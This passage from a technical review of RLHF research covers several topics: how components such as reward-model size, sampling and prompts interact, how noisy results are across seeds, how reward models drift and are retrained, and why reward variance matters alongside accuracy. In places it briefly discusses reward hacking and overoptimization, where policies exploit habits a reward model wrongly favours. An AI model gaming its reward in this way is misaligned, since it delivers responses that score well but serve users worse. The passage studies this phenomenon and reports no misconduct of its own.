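|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, PPO | 9B to 32B reward model | 4 to 16 samples | +1.2 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| Hou and colleagues, GRPO | 9B to 32B reward model | 4 to 16 samples | +1.6 | +1.1 | +1.9 | −0.8 |
| Ivison and colleagues, UltraFeedback reward models | 13B to 70B reward model | Mixed prompts | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
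| Ivison and colleagues, mixture reward models | 13B to 70B reward model | Mixed prompts | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO to PPO | StackExchange to UltraFeedback data | +0.6 | +4.3 | +5.5 | +0.6 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Small to 70B reward model | Llama 2 13B to Llama 3 8B policy | +0.6 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| Ivison and colleagues, 70B reward model | Llama 2 13B to Llama 3 8B policy | Mixed prompts | +3.0 | −0.4 | −3.9 | −6.5 |

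Taken at face value, the results mean that a larger reward model and more samples are substitutes. This is plausible because, if the reward model makes random errors, averaging over 16 responses cancels more of them than averaging over 4, and a reward model with fewer errors leaves less to cancel. But the result varies by benchmark. In the PPO runs, the cross-difference is −1.6 on the MATH benchmark and +0.4 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. With GRPO, it is −1.6 on LiveCodeBench and +1.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. All the trained models score between 52.0 and 53.9, so they may instead be approaching a limit that neither upgrade can raise.

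In contrast, the GSM8K experiment looks like complementarity, since targeted prompts helped with 70B reward models and hurt with the 13B UltraFeedback one. The mixed prompts probably give cross-differences near zero because they weren't an improvement for any of the four reward models. Pairing a better reward model with worse prompts can't show whether good prompts would have helped more with that reward model. The choice of outcome also matters, because the GSM8K experiment measured the one skill that its prompts targeted, while the overall average measures many that they didn't.

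Better data and PPO also look like complements in the table, but PPO uses the dataset both to train the reward model and as the source of prompts. Replacing Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or Nectar (another dataset labelled by a model) with UltraFeedback gives cross-differences of 0.0, +1.1 and +0.9, so the +0.6 for StackExchange is typical. The +0.3 for the reward model and the policy is harder to interpret, because the small reward model had 13 billion parameters for Llama 2 and 8 billion for Llama 3.

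The −6.5 comes almost entirely from one run. With the mixed prompts, the Llama 3 policy's reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, while Llama 2's fell by less than a point. The prompts may have suited Llama 3 badly, but a single bad run could have caused the same drop.

### How much of this is noise?

Training the same pipeline twice with different random seeds produces two somewhat different models. Ivison and colleagues inadvertently give an example, reporting an average of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main comparison but 61.7 for the same set-up in a test of batch sizes. That gap is nearly as large as most of the effects they measured.

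If the gap reflects ordinary variation between runs, one run has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ points. A cross-difference combines four runs, so its standard deviation is twice that, about 0.7. This is a crude estimate from a single pair, and Hou and colleagues' runs may vary more or less. If it is roughly right for both studies, every cross-difference in the table except −6.5 lies within 1.2 standard deviations of zero. The negative sign for reward-model size and samples appears with both PPO and GRPO. This is only weak further evidence that the sign is real, because both sets of runs used the same reward models and starting policy.

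A team would need about eight runs of each of the four pipelines to have an 80% chance of detecting a cross-difference of 0.7 at the usual 5% significance level. Ivison and colleagues' standard PPO run took 60 hours, so 32 such runs would take 80 days on the same hardware.

The effect of a single component is easier to establish because the same comparison can be repeated with different settings of the other components. Ivison and colleagues trained policies with every combination of two reward-model sizes, two reward-model datasets and two prompt sets, giving eight runs and four comparisons per component. The larger reward model helped in all four comparisons, by 0.4 points on average. Using the mixed prompts hurt in all four, by an average of 0.5 points, as did training the reward model on the data mixture, by an average of 1.0. With the same noise estimate, each average has a standard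 error of about 0.25, so the harm from the data mixture is well beyond chance, the harm from the mixed prompts is borderline, and the benefit of the larger reward model is uncertain. PPO's advantage over DPO is better supported, since it appeared on all five datasets and Ivison and colleagues report that it is statistically significant.

Li (2026) later measured the variation between seeds directly in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, using about 240 training runs of Qwen 2.5 models. In one series of five seeds, the GSM8K scores of 1.5B models trained with DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Variation of that size on a single benchmark would give cross-differences a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Li also found that many of the first runs had shown no variation between seeds, because a fault in a standard PyTorch component kept the seed from changing the order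 of the data. Repeating those runs would have made the results look perfectly reliable.

### Later ablations and the dependence on a baseline

Even without noise, a ranking of components is specific to the pipeline in which researchers measured it. In Hou and colleagues' PPO runs, the larger reward model added 1.2 points at 4 samples and 0.6 at 16. A team already using 16 samples would see half the benefit and might rank the reward model below another component.

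Li found a much larger shift of this kind with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and adjusts for response length. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 10.4 points below DPO with a 1.5B starting policy and 2.0 points above it with a 7B one, a cross-difference of about +12. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but at 3B this made little difference to the results. A researcher who tested only the small model would have discarded SimPO, which did best of the methods tried at 7B (Li tested no online reinforcement learning at that size). The order of algorithms also depended on the test. At 1.5B, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, the task they had trained on, but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH benchmark.

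Li ranks model scale far above the other factors, at about 50 points, compared with about 9 for using online rather than offline training and 1 for the choice of loss function. Ivison and colleagues' ranking does not include scale, and the changes compared in the two rankings differ greatly in size. Going from 0.5B to 7B makes the model 14 times larger, while a new loss function may change one line of code. Answer format also distorted some of Li's results at intermediate model sizes. The untrained 3B model got 62.9% of the GSM8K problems right under lenient marking, but 10.7% when the answer had to be in the expected format.

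*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) found nearly the opposite ranking on a different task, answering questions about cause and effect. It compared GRPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning. GRPO did best at both 7B and 32B, and the 14B and 32B models performed similarly after training, so the paper suggests that the choice of algorithm may matter more than model size.

PPO's advantage over DPO hasn't held up in every study either. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on 2B models, and DPO was among the best while PPO was not. But Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, whereas Ivison and colleagues used fixed pairs. PPO's advantage in the 2024 study may therefore have come partly from training on the policy's own responses. Small differences in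 win rate in the 2025 study also mean little, because its judge was right only about 70% of the time and compared each model with the starting policy on just 200 prompts.

The best way to divide a fixed budget also seems to depend on the rest of the pipeline. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) trained models on math with GRPO and varied the share of compute spent on updating the policy rather than generating or scoring responses. For a 3B policy, the share that gave the highest training reward was about 72% with rule-based rewards and 44% with a learned model that scores each step. A high share usually gave the best test accuracy with both kinds of reward. The evidence is weak because the best accuracies under the different rewards were only 1.6 points apart on 500 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone.

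In at least one recent pipeline, an earlier stage of training made a later one more effective. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106B model in eight stages. Reinforcement learning on instruction following improved the model more when it came after a stage of reasoning training than when it came directly after supervised fine-tuning. The team ran most of the stages in only one order, though, so it is unclear how much their gains depended on the stages before them.

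Recent results for larger reward models are more favourable than those of 2024. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) tested reward models from 3B to 70B that kept learning during policy training. Policies trained with small reward models improved faster at first but levelled off lower. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models to judge pairs of responses. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B judge with a 14B one raised the policy's rating by 163 Elo points, which means the better policy should win about 72% of direct comparisons under the gold reward (a 32B model trained on Reddit votes). This gain needn't contradict the small ones Ivison and colleagues found, because the judges had learned from the same gold model that scored the final policies, while Ivison and colleagues'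 11 benchmarks include skills such as factual recall that preference training hardly changes.

Raychev and colleagues also directly compared enlarging the policy with enlarging the judge, and the better choice depended on a third factor, the type of judge. With judges that answered immediately, an 8B policy with a 4B judge was rated 1645, while a 4B policy with an 8B judge was rated 1513. With judges that wrote out their reasoning first, the larger judge did better, at 1488 compared with 1402 for the larger policy. These are single runs, and the two types of judge were also trained differently.

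Even this study can't show whether the policy and the judge are complements, because Raychev and colleagues never enlarged both together. They varied the judge with the policy fixed at 4B, and the policy with the judge fixed at 4B. The formula they fitted to the ratings accounts for about 95% of the variation, but it adds a term for policy size to a term for judge size (on a logarithmic scale), which assumes a cross-difference of zero. Estimating the cross-difference would require at least one more run with each kind of judge, such as an 8B policy trained against a 14B judge.

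## Why do gains in the reward model and the policy stop adding up?

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the policy and the reward model improve together, an experiment that Raychev and colleagues left incomplete. They made ten starting policies from Llama 2 7B, nine by fine-tuning it on 50 to 10,000 answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They also made ten reward models, nine trained on 50 to 100,000 comparisons of such answers. They ran PPO on the pairings of the two, always with the same prompts and settings. GPT-4 graded the policies' answers to test questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers measured the reward models' quality by their accuracy on StackExchange test pairs.

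Final quality at first rose as either the policy or the reward model improved, then levelled off. It was flat across the five best policies, trained on 800 to 10,000 answers, and the five best reward models, trained on 5,000 to 100,000 comparisons. Within that range, a twentyfold increase in preference data brought no further gain.

If the reward model and the policy were only limiting each other, improving both together would raise the result, even if they had to improve in fixed proportions. Here the result stayed flat as either one improved, so something other than their quality scores was holding it down. The cause could have been the optimizer, since each PPO run lasted only 200 steps of 32 responses and trained a small set of added weights. It could also have been the limited knowledge of a 7B model, or a grader that couldn't tell good answers from slightly better ones. Lu and colleagues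 argue that the cause was a poor fit between the reward model and the policy.

### The mismatch

They first checked that each model worked on questions from the other stages of training. A policy fine-tuned on one set of StackExchange questions kept 96% of its score on the questions reserved for reinforcement learning. The reward models also picked the better of two existing answers about as reliably on those questions as on their own test. They still had to check how well the reward models score the policy's own answers, a task those models perform only during policy training.

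Lu and colleagues had the best and fifth-best policies answer the same 1,000 questions. Annotators with expertise in computer science chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it. The best reward model ranked about 40% of the pairs differently from the annotators (the paper's abstract says 35%). Larger reward models did no better, matching the annotators on 60.5% of pairs at 7B parameters, 60.7% at 13B and 60.4% at 70B. When Lu and colleagues removed the questions that produced mismatches and retrained the best pairing of reward model and policy, the final policy improved by a statistically significant amount.

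If this explanation is right, the production function should take as input the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses, rather than its test accuracy. Accuracy on the policy's responses depends on both models. Training the reward model on more comparisons of old StackExchange answers could raise its test accuracy without improving its accuracy on those responses.

### How low is 60%?

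The reward models weren't very accurate on their own test either. The 7B model apparently scored 66.1% and the 70B model 67.6%. The published table lists these figures under the policies and 5.24 to 5.35 under the reward models, but the headings look swapped, because the policies were graded out of ten. The mismatch is therefore a drop of about 6 points. The flat match rate from 7B to 70B is also weak evidence. Test accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, and a match rate measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the match rate could have risen with accuracy without the increase being detectable.

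The pairs were probably harder, too. The test pairs set a high-quality answer against a worse one, but the policies' answers came from two models on the same plateau. On close pairs, people often disagree with each other. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that a person picks it with probability $q$ and the reward model with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. Then

$$P(\text{model and person agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad P(\text{two people agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

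If two people agree on 80% of pairs, a 60% match rate means the reward model is right on 63%. If they agree on only two thirds of pairs, it is right on 67%. That is about what it scored on its own test, so there may be no mismatch to explain.

Lu and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat models to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and its results allow a rough estimate of agreement for that kind of text. Three annotators judged each pair of responses. One reward model matched a randomly chosen label 60.2% of the time overall, and 71.0% of the time on pairs where all three annotators agreed. If it did no better than chance on the other pairs, about half of the pairs were unanimous, and any two annotators agreed about two thirds of the time. Programming questions leave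 less room for taste than character chat, so Lu and colleagues' annotators probably agreed more often. Some mismatch is still likely, but a second label on each of the 1,000 pairs would have shown how much.

Even a real 40% error rate doesn't by itself produce a plateau. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of responses, so they slow training down without stopping it. To cap the final quality, the errors have to favour the same faults again and again. (A reward model can also rank responses correctly and still teach slowly, if its scores for them barely differ.)

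### Filtering prompts with SEAM

Having people label every prompt's responses would be expensive, so Lu and colleagues devised an automatic score called SEAM, after the "seamlessness" between the two models. For each prompt $x$ with a good reference answer $r$, they collect responses $r_i$ that are worse than $r$ and check whether the reward model scores them higher:

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i \pi(r_i\mid x)\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \max\{R(x,r_i)-R(x,r),\,0\}.$$

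A prompt is risky under this definition if the policy is likely to write bad answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers tried three sources of bad answers: 30 poor answers written by GPT-4, the answers to 30 similar questions, and text that a program altered until it scored higher than the reference answer. GPT-4's answers worked best. The altered text worked worst, probably because the policy would almost never write anything like it.

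To avoid a bias against long answers, Lu and colleagues replace the probability with its logarithm divided by the answer's length. This makes the scores negative, and they treat the lowest as the worst. Read literally, the change reverses the effect of likelihood. An overrating of 1 contributes −2 if the normalized log-probability is −2, but −9 if it is −9, so an error counts for more when the policy is less likely to write the response. SEAM may still find prompts with large scoring errors, but it is then a poor measure of whether the policy will produce the misscored responses.

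Removing the 20% of prompts with the lowest scores improved final quality by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. The 7B policy started at a rating of about 5, so the gain was a little over 0.2 points. With the GPT-4 version, better policies and reward models also kept helping somewhat beyond the old plateau. In a later test, removing about 40% of the prompts worked best, and removing more lowered quality again.

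Lu and colleagues also tried keeping the low-scoring prompts and giving both models five extra training examples for each of them. This performed 4% better than standard augmentation and about as well as adding examples for every prompt.

These gains show that some prompts do harm, but not that the harm comes from a poor fit between two particular models. The lowest-scoring fifth of prompts for the best pairing overlapped by 64% with the lowest-scoring fifth for the fifth-best pairing, against 20% expected by chance. Many of these prompts may simply be hard to score. The models are also so similar that they would share many weaknesses, so we can't tell from the overlap whether poor fit is the cause.

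### Retraining on new responses

Filtering avoids responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. Repeating RLHF in rounds, with new comparisons of the current policy's responses each time, is meant to correct those scores. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude among the systems trained this way. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow, since every round needs new labels.

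The Meta team measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. Each reward model in the table was trained on all the comparisons collected up to the month shown. The figures show its accuracy, in percent, on four batches of comparisons from late 2024.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
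| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Accuracy fell by about 15 points on the next month's data, and retraining restored it. On a second kind of data, from annotators' own chats with the model, reward models scored between 50% and 55% on later batches, close to chance.

The movement of the policy can't be the whole reason, because the September reward model scored about the same on all three later batches rather than getting steadily less accurate as newer policies moved further away. Each batch probably has its own peculiarities, from its mix of users, prompts and annotation tasks, and a reward model learns those along with the preferences. Retraining also did little more than keep up, as accuracy on the newest batch was 72.5% in September and 74.2% in December.

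### How much each round gained

Before the product's launch, annotators preferred each new version to the previous one in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, although the reward models had predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. These small gains accumulated, and the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh.

After the launch, Meta compared versions in week-long trials on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight new models increased engagement, but the gains were uneven. Version 11 increased the breadth of engagement, based on how regularly users were active, by 4.5%, and its depth, the amount of activity per active user, by 18.2%. Version 14 increased breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Version 12 left breadth unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored it higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic. Nie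 and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization and now try to keep that percentage below 65%.

Engagement isn't the same as quality, and better reward models account for only part of these gains, because the team was also adding features and changing the training method. Image generation on request added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, and in a separate trial, switching from online DPO to GRPO added 1.5%.

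*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests four rounds of RLHF with a 410M policy, reward models of 70M and 160M, and a 7B gold reward model that supplies the labels. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at that distance. The gains diminished after the third round for most methods, and every method still showed some overoptimization.

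The best results came from training the reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round. But pooling also gives later reward models more data. The second round doubles the dataset, the third increases it by half and the fourth by a third, so gains would probably shrink even if new comparisons were no more useful than old ones. The variant that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons is a better test because it keeps the amount of data constant across rounds. It did worse than pooling but much better than the first round, so comparisons of newer responses do seem to be more useful.

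Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the benefit without new labels. They point out that even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses may not be enough. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly has to make errors somewhere, and training pushes those errors onto responses that are rare in its data. These may be the ones that the policy later writes. Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives each pair the weight

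$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. Pairs that resemble the current policy's output therefore count for more. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response, in percent.

| Task and policy | Original reward model only | One retraining | Two retrainings |
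|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first retraining added almost 9 points on average, and the second added about 3. The second gain was smaller in all six cases. Only the first row averages several seeds, and its second gain of 2.2 points is within the variation between seeds.

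Much of this improvement may not come from the reward model. After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further. In a separate test with one seed, ordinary PPO reached 59.6% and the full method with two retrainings reached 71.7%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The reweighting was also very mild. To keep a few pairs from dominating, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a billion times more likely counted at most about 2% more. Other studies of repeated training could have the same problem, because a new round often changes both the reference policy and the reward model.

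Shorter rounds seem to use labels better. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a 9B Gemma model on labels from a simulated rater. One method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, another retrained the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both after every 64. With the same number of labels, the second and third methods did much better than the first. A fourth method also chose the pairs about which the reward model was least certain, and needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match 200,000 from the starting policy. Part of that saving comes from the choice of pairs, and the simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the results. Frequent updates are also risky, since earlier online methods collapsed after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented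 this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response.

### What retraining doesn't fix

A reward model that stays accurate for one policy may become useless for training another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward model together on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The longer the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it performed and the worse the new one did. The first policy's later behaviour was nearly all good, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the poor behaviour with which a new policy begins. HalfCheetah's reward is far simpler than human preferences about text, but the result suggests a reason to keep old comparisons. Meta kept them when training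 its reward models, which lost almost no accuracy on earlier batches.

Retraining the reward model can also come too late to help the policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's responses had become less varied, so a better reward model had few distinct responses to score. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that feedback has trouble correcting a reward model's errors once the policy no longer produces diverse alternatives. Restarting avoids the problem but throws away the earlier policy training.

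Some newer methods update the reward model during policy training without collecting more human labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the current policy's responses, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains it further on groups of those responses. This is cheaper, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that two models adapting to each other can end up sharing the same errors, and that the process still needs external human preferences.

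Retraining the reward model on known faults doesn't remove all of its errors either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The team then had a language model inspect the policy's responses during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. This allowed longer training and gave better benchmark results. The penalties still helped after the team had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

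## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

Even if retraining the reward model made it rank all of the policy's responses correctly, training the policy could still be slow. Reward accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but methods such as PPO and RLOO change the policy according to how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences in theory and tested them on small language models.

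The simplest case is a policy with a separate adjustable number, a logit $\theta_y$, for every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. If $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big).$$

A response contributes to the update only if the policy is likely to write it and its score differs from the average. If all the likely responses score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, even if the tiny differences between them are in the right order. Reward variance measures this spread. For a given prompt, it is half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled responses:

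$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

### How low variance slows training

Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by $\gamma$. Razin and colleagues proved that

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

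The variance is calculated over the starting policy's responses to each prompt, then averaged over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its weights. The theorem applies to any language model that generates text token by token, but it assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training uses exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps.

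Take four equally likely responses with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Their variance is 0.2. If every gap shrinks tenfold, the scores become 0.08, 0.04, 0 and −0.04. The order is the same, so accuracy is too, but the variance falls a hundredfold to 0.002. If this happens on every prompt, the lower bound on training time rises by a factor of $100^{1/3}$, or about 4.6. (For the simple policy with one logit per response, the exponent is −1/2 and the bound rises tenfold.)

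The proof first bounds the gradient. For the simple policy without a KL penalty, the average score rises at a rate equal to the gradient's squared length, which is never greater than the variance, so low variance makes training start slowly. Razin and colleagues also showed that low variance makes the higher derivatives small, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly once training is under way. The weights and the policy's responses therefore barely change for some time, so the bound also applies to the gold reward, even though training never uses it.

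High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, because the theorem gives only a minimum time. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, gives a partial converse: the expected improvement from one update is at least proportional to the prompt's current reward variance. But that variance can collapse later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt for which the policy often writes a mediocre response and rarely writes the one excellent response. With the true reward, training first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response, then stalls because nearly every sample scores the same. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score, the variance starts lower but the policy reaches the excellent response sooner.

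Uniformly small gaps are also easy to fix, since a team can multiply all the scores by ten. Adam, the usual method for updating a network's weights, largely does this already by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient, so small scores mainly make the KL penalty relatively stronger. Multiplying the scores doesn't help when they are well separated on some prompts and bunched together on others. Razin and colleagues also warn that multiplying them amplifies noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it didn't change the results in their preliminary experiments.

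### Perfect accuracy without progress

Two further theorems compare reward models directly. Both assume exact gradients and the simple policy with one logit per response. The fast cases also assume a small enough KL coefficient.

According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective*, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it much faster. The accurate model scores every response between 0 and a tiny number, in the correct order. The inaccurate model gives one good response $y$ a score of 1 and puts all the others near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training time under this model is at most proportional to $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so fast training is guaranteed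 only if the starting policy already produces $y$ sometimes for the prompt $x$.

The example makes sense because the inaccurate model is right about the response that matters most and wrong only about responses that the policy will stop producing as it trains. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies. Both accurate and inaccurate reward models can train a policy quickly or slowly, so accuracy alone isn't enough to predict the speed of training.

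The other theorem concerns two starting policies with the same expected gold reward. One often writes a good response A and almost never writes an equally good response B, while the other does the reverse. One reward model gives A the top score and everything else the bottom score, and another does the same for B. Each reward model quickly improves the policy that already writes the response it scores highest, but can take arbitrarily long to improve the other policy, because that policy's likely responses all get the same score. Which reward model is better therefore depends on the starting policy, so no single measure of reward-model quality can serve as the input to the production function.

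### The Pythia experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, and then trained it with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and UltraFeedback pairs, all labelled by ArmoRM. They made a sixth by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This kept every ranking correct but left the policy almost nothing to learn from on those prompts.

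| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. Combining them makes sense because variance affects how fast the proxy reward rises, and accuracy affects how much of that rise carries over to the gold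 reward.

These correlations are based on only six reward models. If the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.07 to 0.98 for the 0.83 correlation and −0.89 to 0.69 for the −0.28 correlation. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The contrast between variance and accuracy comes from the sixth model, which the researchers built to have one without the other.

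They repeated the experiment four times with Pythia 1B. The table gives the correlations with the gain in gold reward.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, another gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, another way of scaling rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
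| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance alone predicted the gold reward much less well in the smaller model, though it still predicted the proxy reward, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.94. In the last experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, from 0.685 to 0.755, so variance could explain little.

The variance figures also depend on how Razin and colleagues scaled the rewards. They divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This standard deviation includes differences in average score between prompts, which RLOO ignores because it compares responses to the same prompt. The gold reward's variance of 0.256 implies that about three quarters of its spread was between prompts, so its low variance is partly a result of the scaling. In the fourth experiment, they instead divided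 by the typical spread within a prompt, which gave every reward model the same average variance at the start of training. The original variance figures still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward, so they probably capture something besides the average size of the gaps between responses' scores, such as how evenly those gaps are spread over the prompts.

### Public reward models and different starting policies

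The researchers also trained several starting policies against four public reward models. The table gives each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets and shows the 1B policies' gain in gold reward, averaged over three runs. The GRPO rows repeat the RLOO experiments with GRPO as the optimizer.

| Starting policy | Optimizer | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | GRM-Llama (90.9) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
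|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | RLOO | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | GRPO | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | RLOO | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | GRPO | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | RLOO | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | GRPO | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

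With RLOO, a different reward model did best for each of the smaller policies, as the theorem allows, although the lead on Pythia was within the variation between runs. On the three larger policies, of about 3B parameters, GRM-Llama always came first, though once by a negligible margin. It also has the highest RewardBench score, so the benchmark would have been a reasonable guide for those policies.

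High variance did not guarantee success. RM-Gemma had the highest variance with every policy and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward. But it was the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own responses, and under RLOO it never produced the largest gain in gold reward. On Pythia 1B, the reward model with the lowest variance did best.

### The accuracy paradox

A year earlier, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5-small, T5-base and T5-large (about 60 to 770 million parameters) to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by stopping reward-model training at different points, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance,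 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. Three other reward models scored the finished policies. On all three tasks and at all three sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

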